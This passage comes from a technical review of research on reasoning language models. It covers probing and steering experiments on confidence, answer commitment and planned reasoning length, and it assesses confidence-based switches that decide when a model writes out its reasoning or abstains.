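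The distilled DeepSeek model rarely followed the errors, which Jia and Mu attribute to a trained habit of checking. But it is hard to compare with the other models because the altered steps were in its visible reply, and it may already have worked out the answer in the thinking block before that.

### How much of this is difficulty

Jia and Mu also fitted a statistical model to 28,584 continuations and report that task difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained deviance. Deviance measures how far a statistical model's predictions are from the actual outcomes. The 98.8% is a share of the reduction in deviance that came from difficulty, the type of alteration and their interaction:

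3,567.0 ÷ (3,567.0 + 29.4 + 13.8) = 98.8%

It is not a share of all the variation in the outcomes. Their error rates imply a total deviance of about 32,000, of which difficulty explains only about 11%. "Difficulty" here is a ranking of four groups of questions, so it includes any other differences between those groups.

The type of alteration can matter a lot within one task. On multistep arithmetic, changing a number led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, compared with 18.6% for inserting a false statement in words.

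Within MMLU, where the question format is constant, the share of wrong answers ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in "global facts", although the second figure comes from only 54 continuations. Global facts mostly tests recall, where written reasoning rarely helps. The model may have followed the altered steps there because it had little confidence in its own answer, especially since some of those steps simply stated that a wrong option was correct. If so, the test partly measures low confidence rather than how much the model needs to reason.

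Models might also make more mistakes on hard questions after any interruption. Suppose that a harmless rewording of one step would cause Gemma to get 4% of the GSM8K problems it had just solved wrong, and 40% of the BIG-Bench Hard ones. Harmless edits alone would then produce almost the same error rates as those in the table.

Jia and Mu do not report a control with harmless edits, which would be needed to rule this out. Cutting an unaltered chain short would not be enough, because their model always output the most likely next token and would normally produce the same continuation again. They varied the size of the numerical errors and found that it made little difference, but we would expect the same result if any disturbance were enough to produce the effect.

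Other results suggest that interruption is not the whole explanation. The gap between 64.5% and 18.6% on multistep arithmetic shows that the content of the change matters. Lanham and colleagues also had a model paraphrase the beginning of each chain before the original model continued, and accuracy barely changed on almost all of their tasks. But their test included questions the original model had first answered incorrectly, so new errors and new correct answers could have cancelled out.

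### What else a probe may detect

Probes could predict with about 75% accuracy which of the three outcomes would follow an altered step. Steering along the probe's direction did not change the outcome, even over thousands of continuations. When Jia and Mu steered along eight directions at once, they changed the outcome in 14 of the 57 cases where the model had followed the error. The probes evidently found information that predicts the outcome but has little effect on it, unlike the probes for early answers and tool decisions.

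The 75% also replaced an earlier figure of 99.9%, which was based on labels from keyword rules. Those labels partly reflected the type of alteration, so the probe could score well by recognising the alteration.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode in Language Model*. They trained probes on Qwen3-14B that distinguished deduction, induction and inference to the best explanation with 100% accuracy. But each kind of reasoning came from a different benchmark, so a probe could succeed by recognising the benchmark. When they removed information about the source, number of options and response length, accuracy fell to chance.

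This shows that the perfect score was not evidence of separate kinds of reasoning, but such differences may still exist. Each kind of reasoning came from its own source, so removing the effect of source also removed any effect of the kind of reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they may have removed a real signal. The objection applies less to the probes in *Reasoning Theater*, which predict one of four letters within a single benchmark. It is more serious for any probe meant to detect difficulty or the need to reason by comparing benchmarks.

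Using equal numbers of easy and hard questions does not stop a probe from relying on difficulty to predict whether a model will answer correctly. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) trained probes to make this prediction for Qwen3-8B on 750 easy and 750 hard problems from MATH. After only four tokens of reasoning, the probe scored 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the model solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a probe that detected only which group a problem came from would score about 0.77.

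The scores within each group are more informative, at 0.77 for easy problems and 0.72 for hard ones. They suggest that the activations contain an early signal of success beyond the difference between easy and hard problems. Part of that signal may reflect length, because David stopped the model at 512 tokens. About 620 answers were wrong and 566 chains reached the limit, so many of the wrong answers may be unfinished. The probe also predicts only whether the model will be right, so a high score does not show that the model has settled on an answer.

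### Writing after the answer is settled

The evidence that models settle on an answer early is strongest for recall questions and one-step calculations. On these tasks, models often keep writing after their answer has become predictable, and changing the early answer can change the final one. A model that wrote only until it had solved the problem would stop sooner, so difficulty alone does not explain why models write. Difficulty does help explain when the answer settles, which is later on longer sums and in smaller models.

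DeepSeek-R1 wrote out its reasoning even in the 215 responses where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. The model may not use the information that the probe finds, or its training may have taught it to write regardless. Boppana and colleagues favour a version of the second explanation, in which reinforcement learning mainly rewards correct answers, so it encourages relevant and accurate text but does little to encourage short text or an early answer.

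Stopping DeepSeek-R1 at 95% confidence on MMLU-Redux reduced its accuracy by about 3%, so the reasoning after that point sometimes corrected an answer that had looked settled.

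## Experiments that change confidence inside the model

A probe can show that DeepSeek-R1 has a settled answer while it is still writing, but not whether its confidence in that answer affects when it stops. Steering can test this by changing the model's confidence while keeping the question and prompt the same, so neither can explain a change in how much the model writes.

### How to build a direction

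Researchers usually build a steering direction, *v*, as Cheng and colleagues did with high and low confidence, by subtracting one group's average activations from another's. The groups could also be easy and hard problems. The researchers then add a multiple of *v* to the model's activations, *h*, as it runs:

new *h* = *h* + α*v*

A positive α pushes the model towards its usual state on hard problems, and a negative α pushes it away.

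Real activations consist of thousands of numbers at each layer, but the calculation is the same with two. Suppose that two easy problems produce the activations (1, 0) and (3, 2), and two hard ones produce (4, 3) and (6, 5):

mean(hard) = (5, 4)

mean(easy) = (2, 1)

*v* = mean(hard) − mean(easy) = (5, 4) − (2, 1) = (3, 3)

With α = 0.5, an activation of (2, 1) becomes (3.5, 2.5), which is halfway from the easy average to the hard one.

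Suppose also that the first number affects how long the model thinks, while the second only reflects how much geometry a problem contains, and that the hard problems happened to contain more geometry. Adding *v* would lengthen the reasoning, but this wouldn't show that *v* is the model's sense of difficulty. Half of *v* is about geometry, and the first number might reflect something other than difficulty, such as a plan to write a lot. Subtracting averages removes features that vary at random within each group, but it keeps everything that differs between the groups.

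### A direction built from hard and easy problems

Before steering any model, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* whether a reasoning model's activations can predict how much it will write. They took the activations at the token that opens the thinking block, before the model had written any reasoning, and trained a linear predictor of the number of thinking tokens on 90% of the MATH problems. On the other 10%, its predictions correlated with the actual number at 0.84 for a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and at above 0.8 for models of other sizes.

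Like David's probe, this predictor could do fairly well by detecting only how hard a problem is, because models write more on problems from the higher of MATH's five difficulty levels.

Sheng and colleagues then subtracted the average activation at level 1 from the average at each of the other levels, which gave four directions. These were almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in most models, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The directions were also longer for harder levels, roughly in proportion to the extra tokens the models wrote. This looks like a single internal scale, but using the same level-1 average for all four directions also makes them more alike, because anything peculiar to the easiest problems appears in each one.

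Finally, they averaged the four directions and added the result at every layer, or subtracted it. The table shows the effect on GPQA Diamond, with accuracy in brackets:

| Thinking tokens | Subtracted (−0.2) | No steering | Added (+0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 6,490 (48%) | 8,088 (61%) | 9,863 (56%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 266 (17%) | 5,881 (56%) | 7,274 (54%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 886 (15%) | 6,366 (51%) | 5,137 (50%) |
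| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,022 (6%) | 6,998 (34%) | 8,380 (40%) |

Subtracting the direction always shortened the reasoning, and adding it lengthened the reasoning in every model tested except the 14-billion-parameter one. The largest reductions are poor evidence about how models decide what to write. Three of the models scored below the roughly 25% expected from guessing on GPQA's four-option questions, probably because they often failed to give a usable answer. This suggests that strong steering damaged them. Gentler steering is more informative. At a quarter of the strong setting, QwQ-32B wrote 8% fewer tokens and lost less than one point of accuracy.

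In one of their examples of gentler steering, the model skipped repeated checks of its answer. Asked for the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 and so on up to −100, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B normally wrote 2,253 tokens. It paired the terms, then added the odd and even numbers separately, then used a formula, and got −50 each time. With the direction subtracted, it answered −50 after pairing the terms.

### Difficulty, topic or planned length

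The direction might carry the difficulty of a problem, its topic, or the amount that the model plans to write.

The direction is unlikely to reflect only mathematical topics. Sheng and colleagues did not match the MATH difficulty levels by subject, so the hardest level may contain a different mix of subjects from the easiest. But the direction, which came only from mathematics, also changed how much the models wrote about science and code. When QwQ-32B had to work out what a piece of code would output, it wrote 1,054 tokens with the direction subtracted, 1,682 normally and 2,927 with the direction added.

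Difficulty and planned length are harder to separate, because they rise together in MATH. Sheng and colleagues point out that when they put the direction through their length predictor, it usually gave a positive number of tokens. This adds little, because the predictor is linear. If *w* stands for its weights, then

*w* · *v* = average predicted length for hard problems − average predicted length for easy ones

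Any working predictor will give longer predictions for the hard problems, so this difference must be positive even if *v* encodes only difficulty.

Better evidence comes from prompts that make a model write more without changing the question. Sheng and colleagues altered 100 ordinary questions with an attack designed to make reasoning models overthink. The predictor's length estimates were much higher for the altered versions, so they depended on more than the difficulty of the original question. But the attack may have worked by adding text that itself looked difficult, so this result does not fully separate expected length from difficulty.

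Subtracting the direction also raised the score of the token that closes the thinking block, and affected it much more than randomly chosen tokens. To test whether this explained the shorter thinking, Sheng and colleagues doubled that token's score without changing the activations. Four of the five models wrote about as much as before. The fifth, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, cut its thinking from 3,393 tokens to 1,013, but its visible answer grew from 386 tokens to 5,795 and its accuracy fell from 92% to 56%. It had probably moved its reasoning into the answer. Subtracting the direction had shortened the thinking without lengthening the answer, so it must do more than make the model close the block.

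I think it is safest to say that the direction represents planned length, since length is what changed when the researchers used it. A model that judged a problem's difficulty and then planned a length to match would produce the same results.

A plan made before the reasoning starts also cannot fully explain the reasoning's length. The activations at the opening of the thinking block depend only on the prompt, so they are identical each time a model attempts the same question, yet the attempts differ a lot in length. The cause of those differences must arise while the model is reasoning.

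### A direction built from stated confidence

Cheng and colleagues looked for such a cause at the points where a model proposes an answer and could stop. They used three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters: Qwen 3, Olmo 3 and a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The models usually proposed the same answer several times before finishing. The next word was "Wait", "But" or a similar word 52% to 62% of the time after an early proposal, depending on the model, and less than 2% of the time after the last one.

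At each proposal, the researchers added the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and calculated the average digit that the model would give. They built the confidence direction from 100 high-confidence and 100 low-confidence proposals. They also built a commitment direction:

*v*(commitment) = mean(activations at last proposals) − mean(activations at earlier proposals)

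Subtracting the confidence direction could make the distilled model recheck even a very easy problem. In one example, Carrie has ten twenty-dollar bills and 140 quarters, and spends all the quarters and three-fifths of the bills on lunch. The model would normally have calculated 35 + 120 = 155, stated that it was confident, and finished. With confidence subtracted, it reached the same total but then wrote "Wait, hold on, let me think again" and reread the question. Since the problem was the same, its difficulty cannot explain the extra checking.

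When steering began at an early proposal and continued to the end, adding confidence cut about 1,300 tokens and 4.2 later proposals on average, while subtracting it added about 2,500 tokens and 4.8 proposals. Subtracting confidence from the last proposal onward added only about 370 tokens, so a model that was about to finish was harder to restart.

Accuracy changed little, partly because the models rarely changed their answers with or without steering. When Olmo 3 proposed a wrong answer to a question it had solved in another attempt, it went on to reach the right answer 16% of the time without steering, 11% when steering raised its confidence and 18% when steering lowered it. Lowering confidence therefore led to a lot of checking but few corrections.

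Models tend to become more confident as they work, so the confidence direction might only have separated late proposals from early ones. Cheng and colleagues tested this by recomputing the direction from high- and low-confidence proposals at similar positions. Matching the proposals this way removed 83% of the difference in position, and the new direction kept 89% of the effect on backtracking.

They did not match the two groups by problem. High-confidence proposals probably came more often from easy problems, so the confidence direction may partly represent the difficulty that Sheng and colleagues were looking for. The two directions could even be largely the same with opposite signs, but neither team compared them.

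### The effect works in one direction

Each direction could change backtracking, but only one of them could change stated confidence by much. The table gives the difference between subtracting a direction and adding it, first in the probability that the next word would begin some backtracking and then in stated confidence on the 0–9 scale:

| | Backtracking, confidence direction | Backtracking, commitment direction | Stated confidence, confidence direction | Stated confidence, commitment direction |
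|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.59 | 0.56 | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.65 | 0.64 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.74 | 0.81 | 6.1 | 0.6 |

The confidence direction changed backtracking about as much as the commitment direction did, even though only the commitment direction came from examples of stopping and continuing. But the commitment direction changed stated confidence by at most about a point. If a single internal state controlled both backtracking and stated confidence, either direction should have changed both.

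The result suggests that confidence affects the decision to stop, but that pushing a model to stop does not make it much more confident. This supports the version of the second explanation that involves confidence.

This result leaves open whether there is a separate commitment signal. We would expect such a signal to make a model finish without making it more confident, but a direction that simply changed the next word would do the same. The words that each direction makes more likely suggest this simpler explanation. In Olmo 3, adding the confidence direction made words such as "flawless" more likely, and subtracting it did the same for words such as "questionable". Subtracting the commitment direction made "However" and "But" more likely, and adding it did the same for the beginning of the token that closes the thinking block.

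Cheng and colleagues also noticed that models sometimes stop without being confident, and that their output gives the long time already spent on the problem as the reason. Confidence cannot be the only reason for stopping in these cases. Other possible reasons include a commitment signal and a learned habit of finishing after a certain length.

### Confidence in ordinary reasoning

Steering experiments show that confidence can change how much a model writes, but not that it usually does so without steering.

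Without steering, stated confidence was only weakly related to stopping. Across all the proposals, the rank correlation between confidence and whether a proposal was the last was 0.15. Comparing proposals only within the same response raised it to 0.22. Neither correlation could have reached 1, because each response has only one last proposal and often many earlier ones. The maximums were 0.59 and 0.57, so the observed correlations were about a quarter and two-fifths of what was possible. In responses that ended with a wrong answer, the correlation across all proposals was only 0.01.

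Stated confidence may be a poor measure of the internal state. To check, Cheng and colleagues measured how far the activations at each proposal lay along the confidence direction without steering. On a test set with equal numbers of last and earlier proposals, this measure's correlation with stopping was 0.49 in Olmo 3 and 0.64 in Qwen 3, compared with 0.33 and 0.26 for stated confidence. In these two models, the internal state that steering changes therefore also varies with stopping when no steering is applied.

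The correlation was zero in the distilled model, although steering worked as well there as in the other models. The internal measure predicted whether the next word would begin backtracking, but not whether the model was about to finish. Cheng and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may strengthen the link between confidence and stopping, because Olmo 3 and Qwen 3 had this training and the distilled model did not. Three models are too few to test that, and they differ in other ways.

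The text itself can also make a model stop. Cheng and colleagues took early proposals that the model would have followed with backtracking. They either steered the model at the last token of the proposal or added another sentence after it, and counted how often the model closed its thinking block within the next 128 tokens:

| Increase in closing the thinking block (points) | Neutral sentence added | Confident sentence added | Steering at one token |
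|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 6 | 16 | 11 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 18 | 27 | 16 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 24 | 44 | 26 |

The neutral sentence was "So the answer is", followed by the answer the model had just given. It contained no new information and no expression of confidence, yet in two of the three models it had about as much effect as steering. Models often state their answer twice in a row just before finishing, so they may have learned to treat the repetition as a sign that the reasoning is over. The habit explanation predicts this kind of effect. Steering was much better than either sentence at preventing backtracking immediately after the proposal.

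Cheng and colleagues also added a little confidence from the first token, before the model had proposed any answer. This shortened the reasoning by 8% to 20% on average. Olmo 3's accuracy on AIME 2026 fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, but most of this loss disappeared when steering began only after 5,000 tokens. Too much confidence early on may stop a model from reconsidering a bad approach. But the fall is only about six of 120 attempts, so it could partly be chance.

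These directions had much clearer effects than those Jia and Mu used when trying to change whether a model followed an error in its reasoning.

### Confidence and the choice not to answer

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) compared how confidence and difficulty affect whether a model declines to answer. The steering experiments above studied other behaviours and did not compare the two effects on the same one. Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B 1,000 factual questions with four options each, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010.

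The models first had to choose one of four options, and the researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. They had used separate questions to adjust these probabilities to match how often the model was right. The models then saw the same questions with a fifth option to choose when none of the answers was clearly correct. GPT-4o chose the fifth option 56.6% of the time.

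To compare confidence with difficulty, Kumaran and colleagues put both into one equation for the probability that a model abstains:

Pr(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β₁ × confidence + β₂ × difficulty score)

Here σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. The β values are weights that the researchers estimated from the models' choices. The difficulty score is the share of 20 attempts in which GPT-4o got the question right, so a high score means an easy question.

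With confidence alone in the equation, the estimates for GPT-4o were β₀ = 2.75 and β₁ = −4.87. Its chance of abstaining at two levels of confidence is then

confidence 0.5: σ(2.75 − 4.87 × 0.5) ≈ 58%

confidence 0.6: σ(2.75 − 4.87 × 0.6) ≈ 46%

so ten points more confidence made GPT-4o about 12 points less likely to abstain.

They also added measures of the question's wording and subject, and of how easily the relevant facts could be found on Wikipedia. To compare weights on different scales, they calculated the effect of a typical change (one standard deviation) in each measure. Confidence had an effect of 0.99, about ten times that of difficulty or any other measure.

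Difficulty may still have mattered, because the equation estimates only what it adds once we know the model's confidence. If hard questions lower a model's confidence, and low confidence makes it abstain, difficulty will add almost nothing to the equation even though it led to the abstention. On its own, difficulty predicted GPT-4o's abstentions, though much less well than confidence did.

The tenfold figure also comes from GPT-4o. In Gemma, difficulty still had a clear effect after the researchers accounted for confidence. The comparison understates the effect of difficulty in Gemma, DeepSeek and Qwen, because the researchers measured each model's own confidence but used GPT-4o's results to score difficulty for all of them. A question that is hard for GPT-4o may be easy for Gemma. When the researchers also scored difficulty with Gemma's own results, those scores correlated with the GPT-4o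 scores at only 0.44.

### Steering a model to abstain

A regression shows that confidence and abstention go together, but not that one causes the other. Kumaran and colleagues therefore steered Gemma 3 27B on 500 questions. They built their direction from 25 questions with a high margin and 25 with a low one:

margin = probability of the best answer − probability of abstaining

Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions without steering. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% with the strongest low-confidence steering and 53.7% with the strongest high-confidence steering, presumably because in the second case it answered questions on which it would otherwise have abstained.

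The change is large, but the direction does not represent confidence alone. The researchers built it using a margin that includes the probability of abstaining, so it partly reflects the behaviour they then used it to change. The two groups still differed more in confidence than in abstention. The average probability of the best answer was 0.64 in one group and 0.29 in the other, while the average probability of abstaining was 0.12 and 0.27 respectively. A direction built from confidence measured before the fifth option was added would have been a cleaner test.

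Steering could have reduced abstention by making Gemma more confident in its answers or by lowering the confidence at which it would answer. Kumaran and colleagues used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect came from each. The method multiplies how much steering changes an intermediate quantity by how strongly that quantity predicts the outcome.

For the first route, one unit of steering raised the margin by about 0.107, and each unit of margin changed the log-odds of abstaining by −5.15:

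0.107 × (−5.15) ≈ −0.55

This route accounts for about 67% of the total effect of one unit of steering, which was −0.82. A change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision accounts for another 26%, or −0.22. A further −0.32 did not pass through either route. These three parts add up to −1.09, more than the total. This can happen in a logistic model, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

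A bigger problem is that the margin and the outcome are almost the same measurement. Gemma always gave the option with the highest probability, so it abstained exactly when the margin was negative, meaning that abstaining was more probable than its best answer. Anything that made Gemma abstain less had to raise the margin, whether or not it involved confidence, so the analysis can't show that the effect came through confidence. The researchers also adjusted for difficulty, but that does not solve this problem.

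The regression is better evidence on this point because it uses confidence from before the models could abstain. Confidence was not the only factor, though. Gemma's activations from the first round predicted whether it would later abstain, even after Kumaran and colleagues adjusted for measured and stated confidence, the probabilities of all four options, and difficulty. They do not know what extra information the activations contain.

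### The threshold for acting on confidence

A model that acts on its confidence also needs a threshold for answering, and this threshold seemed to differ between models. With the same questions and instructions, and difficulty held at its average, the estimated threshold, where a model was equally likely to answer or abstain, was 38% confidence for Gemma, 68% for Qwen and 74% for DeepSeek. Training may have made some models more cautious than others.

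Prompts can move the threshold too. In another experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated level, and varied that level from 0% to 100%. For GPT-4o, the stated level and the model's own confidence had similarly large effects on abstention (1.03 and 1.09), while difficulty had an effect of only 0.05. The model did not follow the instruction exactly. At 80% confidence, it was as likely to abstain as to answer when the stated level was 46%, rather than 80%.

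Gemma largely ignored the same instruction. It abstained on less than 5% of questions until the stated level reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the instruction, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions when the stated level was 100%. They used the most effective paraphrase for the main experiment. Confidence predicted Gemma's abstentions there too, but the wording of the prompt determined whether the model acted on its confidence at all. This fits the idea that the explanations combine and that prompt format helps set the threshold.

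Most of the models in the experiment could write at most three tokens, so an unsure model could guess or abstain but could not work anything out. The researchers allowed DeepSeek up to 5,000 tokens because it kept writing more than the single number the prompt asked for.

Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether confidence also triggers reasoning, for example by making a model check a step or abandon an approach. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest it can, at least in a model that is already reasoning. No model in these experiments could choose between answering at once and writing out its reasoning first.

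## How well confidence tracks the need to reason

If confidence decides when a model writes out its reasoning, the writing will help most when that confidence is accurate. But confidence could be accurate about either of two things: whether an immediate answer would be right, or how much written reasoning would improve it. Suppose a model answers three questions many times, both at once and after reasoning:

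| | Right at once | Right after reasoning | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is 2 plus 3? | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Is 10,403 prime? | 20% | 95% | 75 |
| When was an obscure composer born? | 5% | 5% | 0 |

A perfectly calibrated model would give its immediate answers 100%, 20% and 5% confidence. If it reasoned whenever its confidence was below 50%, it would reason about both the prime number and the composer, but this would help only with the prime number. For the composer, it could list plausible years but would have no way to choose between them.

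Calibrated confidence does put a ceiling on the gain, because accuracy can't exceed 100%:

gain from reasoning ≤ 1 − confidence

Reasoning can add at most 5 percentage points to an answer that starts with 95% confidence, but it might add 95 points or none to an answer that starts with 5%. High confidence is therefore a good reason to skip reasoning, but low confidence alone doesn't show that reasoning would help.

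*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* shows the two coming apart in a 32-billion-parameter forecasting model. Before the model reasoned, the researchers measured how widely its forced answer was spread over the possible answers, using entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of each candidate answer. The entropy *H* is 0 if one answer has all the probability and about 0.69 if two answers are equally likely. Reasoning raised accuracy from 54% to 56% in the third of questions with the lowest entropy, from 35% to 39% in the middle third and from 9% to 13% in the highest third. The paper concludes that reasoning helps mainly in the middle third, but the highest third also gained four points, which is only about four questions. The clearer result is that the highest third gained so little even though 91% of its immediate answers were wrong. The prompts for those questions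 rarely contained the answer.

Reasoning does help models recall some facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes facts a model never stored from facts it stored but can't recall directly. For example, a model might give the same wrong answer eight times when asked where Oasis played their first show, but reach the right one by recalling that the band formed in Manchester and that a club there, the Boardwalk, hosted new bands. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) also finds that reasoning helps on factual questions that mostly take a single step. The composer example therefore holds only if the model never learned the date, and low confidence does not show whether it did.

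### Confidence as a switch

Developers can train models to choose when to think, but a simpler method is to let an existing confidence signal choose. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?*, had models answer directly first, and then answer again with reasoning if their confidence was below a threshold. They compared four signals:

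- *Perplexity* is higher when the model gave the tokens of its answer lower probabilities. For a two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, it is 1/√(0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 1.67, compared with 1 for complete certainty.
- *Margin* is the gap in probability between the model's two most likely predictions.
- *P(True)* is the probability that the model gives to "True" when it sees its answer again and has to label it true or false.
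- *Stated confidence* is a number from 0 to 1 that the model gives with its answer.

The researchers used about 10,000 questions from seven sets, which covered commonsense, general knowledge, mathematics, science and legal reasoning. They set each threshold on a tenth of the questions, aiming to lose no more than one point of accuracy compared with always reasoning. The best signal for each model gave these results:

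| | GPT-OSS-20B (margin) | Qwen3-32B (P(True)) | Qwen3-8B (P(True)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, never reasoning | 54.1% | 67.8% | 57.8% |
| Accuracy, always reasoning | 79.9% | 83.8% | 79.1% |
| Accuracy with the switch | 79.1% | 82.8% | 78.4% |
| Questions that got reasoning | 68% | 74% | 91% |
| Tokens saved per question | 65 | 171 | 87 |
| Tokens saved by never reasoning | 483 | 879 | 1,265 |

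If GPT-OSS-20B had reasoned about a random 68% of the questions, its expected accuracy would have been

0.68 × 79.9% + 0.32 × 54.1% ≈ 71.6%

The switch did much better, but this comparison overstates its advantage. It skipped the reasoning on 32% of questions but saved only 13% of the tokens, so the questions it skipped would mostly have had short chains. Random skipping that saved the same 65 tokens would have scored about 76.4%, still below the switch's 79.1%.

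Lewis-Lim and colleagues also calculated how well a perfect switch would do, one that turns reasoning on exactly when the model's direct answer is wrong. With this switch, GPT-OSS-20B would reach 85.0% accuracy while reasoning on 45.9% of the questions, and would save 187 tokens per question. This is more accurate than always reasoning because reasoning sometimes turned a right answer into a wrong one.

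Even this perfect switch predicts only whether the model would be correct without reasoning, not whether reasoning would help. GPT-OSS-20B was still wrong on 15.0% of the questions after reasoning about them, so about a third of the switch's reasoning didn't correct the answer. A switch that could predict the gain would have reasoned about only 30.9% of the questions, with the same accuracy. In the two Qwen models, nearly two-fifths of the perfect switch's reasoning was wasted.

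The real signals were unreliable. P(True) was the best signal for both Qwen models but often did worse than random switching in GPT-OSS-20B. No signal beat random switching at every threshold in Qwen3-8B. Stated confidence was nearly useless, since all three models had to reason about at least 99% of the questions to keep accuracy within a point.

Results also varied by task. The two larger models could save 30% to 50% of their tokens on general knowledge and some commonsense questions without losing accuracy. They saved little on GSM8K because most direct answers were wrong, so they could seldom skip reasoning safely. On GPQA, choosing perfectly when to reason would have saved more, but the signals did not separate right answers from wrong ones well enough.

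Many of the errors were unnecessary reasoning. On 50.8% of the questions, Qwen3-8B reasoned even though its direct answer was already right. In one example, a model correctly answered that a used glass goes in the dishwasher, but P(True) was only 0.59, so the switch turned on reasoning.

The forecasting study had more success with a small classifier that used the spread of the model's forced answers. It saved 30% to 47% of the tokens and kept accuracy within about a point. Accuracy was easy to preserve because reasoning raised it by only 1.9 points. Skipping 40% of the reasoning at random should lower accuracy by about 0.4 × 1.9 ≈ 0.8 points. A switch based on stated confidence helped little here too, which the paper attributes to stated confidence reflecting how hard a question was, not whether reasoning would change the answer.

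### Choosing before the first step

Tan, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Zero-Step Thinking*, tested whether reasoning models can make this choice before they write anything. Most of the seven switching methods they tested come from research on stopping reasoning early, where they can use the reasoning written so far. In this test, the methods had only the question and a fake, finished thinking block, such as "Okay, I think I have finished thinking."

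The models were three Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The table shows two of the methods in the 7-billion-parameter model, with average tokens in brackets. The random rows give the expected accuracy of random switching that uses the same number of tokens:

| | GSM8K | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always thinking | 92.3% (1,687) | 93.0% (4,100) | 47.5% (8,447) |
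| Never thinking | 87.6% (268) | 78.0% (781) | 19.2% (688) |
| Stated confidence | 89.5% (691) | 82.6% (1,776) | 29.3% (4,093) |
| Random, same tokens | 89.0% | 82.5% | 31.6% |
| Entropy of a trial answer | 92.2% (1,505) | 92.6% (3,871) | 48.0% (6,693) |
| Random, same tokens | 91.7% | 92.0% | 41.1% |

On MATH500, for instance, 1,776 tokens is 30% of the way from 781 to 4,100, so random switching should recover 30% of the 15-point accuracy gap and score 82.5%. Stated confidence therefore did about as well as random switching on the mathematics sets and slightly worse on GPQA Diamond.

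Entropy did better, especially on GPQA Diamond, but Tan and colleagues chose its thresholds by hand after seeing the results. No method was consistently best. When the researchers varied the thresholds, every method beat random switching in the smallest model, but even the best one sometimes did worse than random switching in the 7-billion-parameter model.

In the largest model, the two modes that the switch selects between produced similar amounts of text. With the fake thinking block, the model still wrote 1,280 tokens per GSM8K problem, compared with 1,453 normally, and on MATH500 it wrote slightly more than usual. Tan and colleagues suspect that it had learned to reason so thoroughly that it started reasoning again after the closed block. Such a strong habit would hide any effect of confidence on whether the model writes out its reasoning.

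The same problem could affect the "direct" answers in the study by Lewis-Lim and colleagues, who requested direct answers but did not force them. Ariel and colleagues found that models often reason in answers requested this way.

### Confidence as readiness to stand by an answer

Stated confidence may be a poor signal for when to reason because it partly measures something other than the chance of being right. Kumaran found that it was a better predictor of whether a model would later stand by its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right. The models stated their confidence before the prompt mentioned this choice.

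Kumaran scored how well confidence predicted each outcome. The score for correctness is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. The score for the decision compares committed answers with abandoned ones in the same way. The difference between them is

gap = score for the decision − score for correctness

Four models answered two sets of questions without reasoning. When they stated their confidence on a ten-step verbal scale, like the one from "No chance" to "Almost certain" that Kumaran and colleagues used earlier, the gap was between 0.05 and 0.26. For output probabilities, the median gap was only 0.02.

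A positive gap does not yet show a separate commitment signal. Suppose that stated confidence is only a rough estimate of being right, and a model abstains whenever it is below 60. Confidence will then predict the decision perfectly and correctness imperfectly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that output probabilities could explain:

1. Use the calibrated output probability as a measure of the evidence that an answer is right.
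2. Fit a line that predicts stated confidence from this probability.
3. Subtract the predicted confidence from the stated confidence to get a residual.
4. Test whether the residual predicts correctness, the decision or neither.

For example, two answers might each have an output probability of 0.6, and the line might predict a stated confidence of 75 for both. If the model states 85 for the first and 65 for the second, the residuals are +10 and −10. If a higher residual reflects stronger commitment, the model should be more likely to stand by the first answer, even though it is no more likely to be right.

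When Kumaran removed output probabilities from stated confidence, the residual predicted the decision in all eight combinations of model and question set, with a median score of 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. Its median score for correctness was 0.49. When Kumaran instead removed stated confidence from output probabilities, the residual predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63).

The analysis shows that stated confidence and the later decision share something that has little to do with correctness, but it is less clear that this is a commitment signal. Kumaran reasons that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of being right, the residual would predict neither the decision nor correctness. That holds if the noise enters only when the model states its confidence. If the estimate itself is mistaken and also drives the decision, the residual will predict the decision but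 not correctness, which is what Kumaran found.

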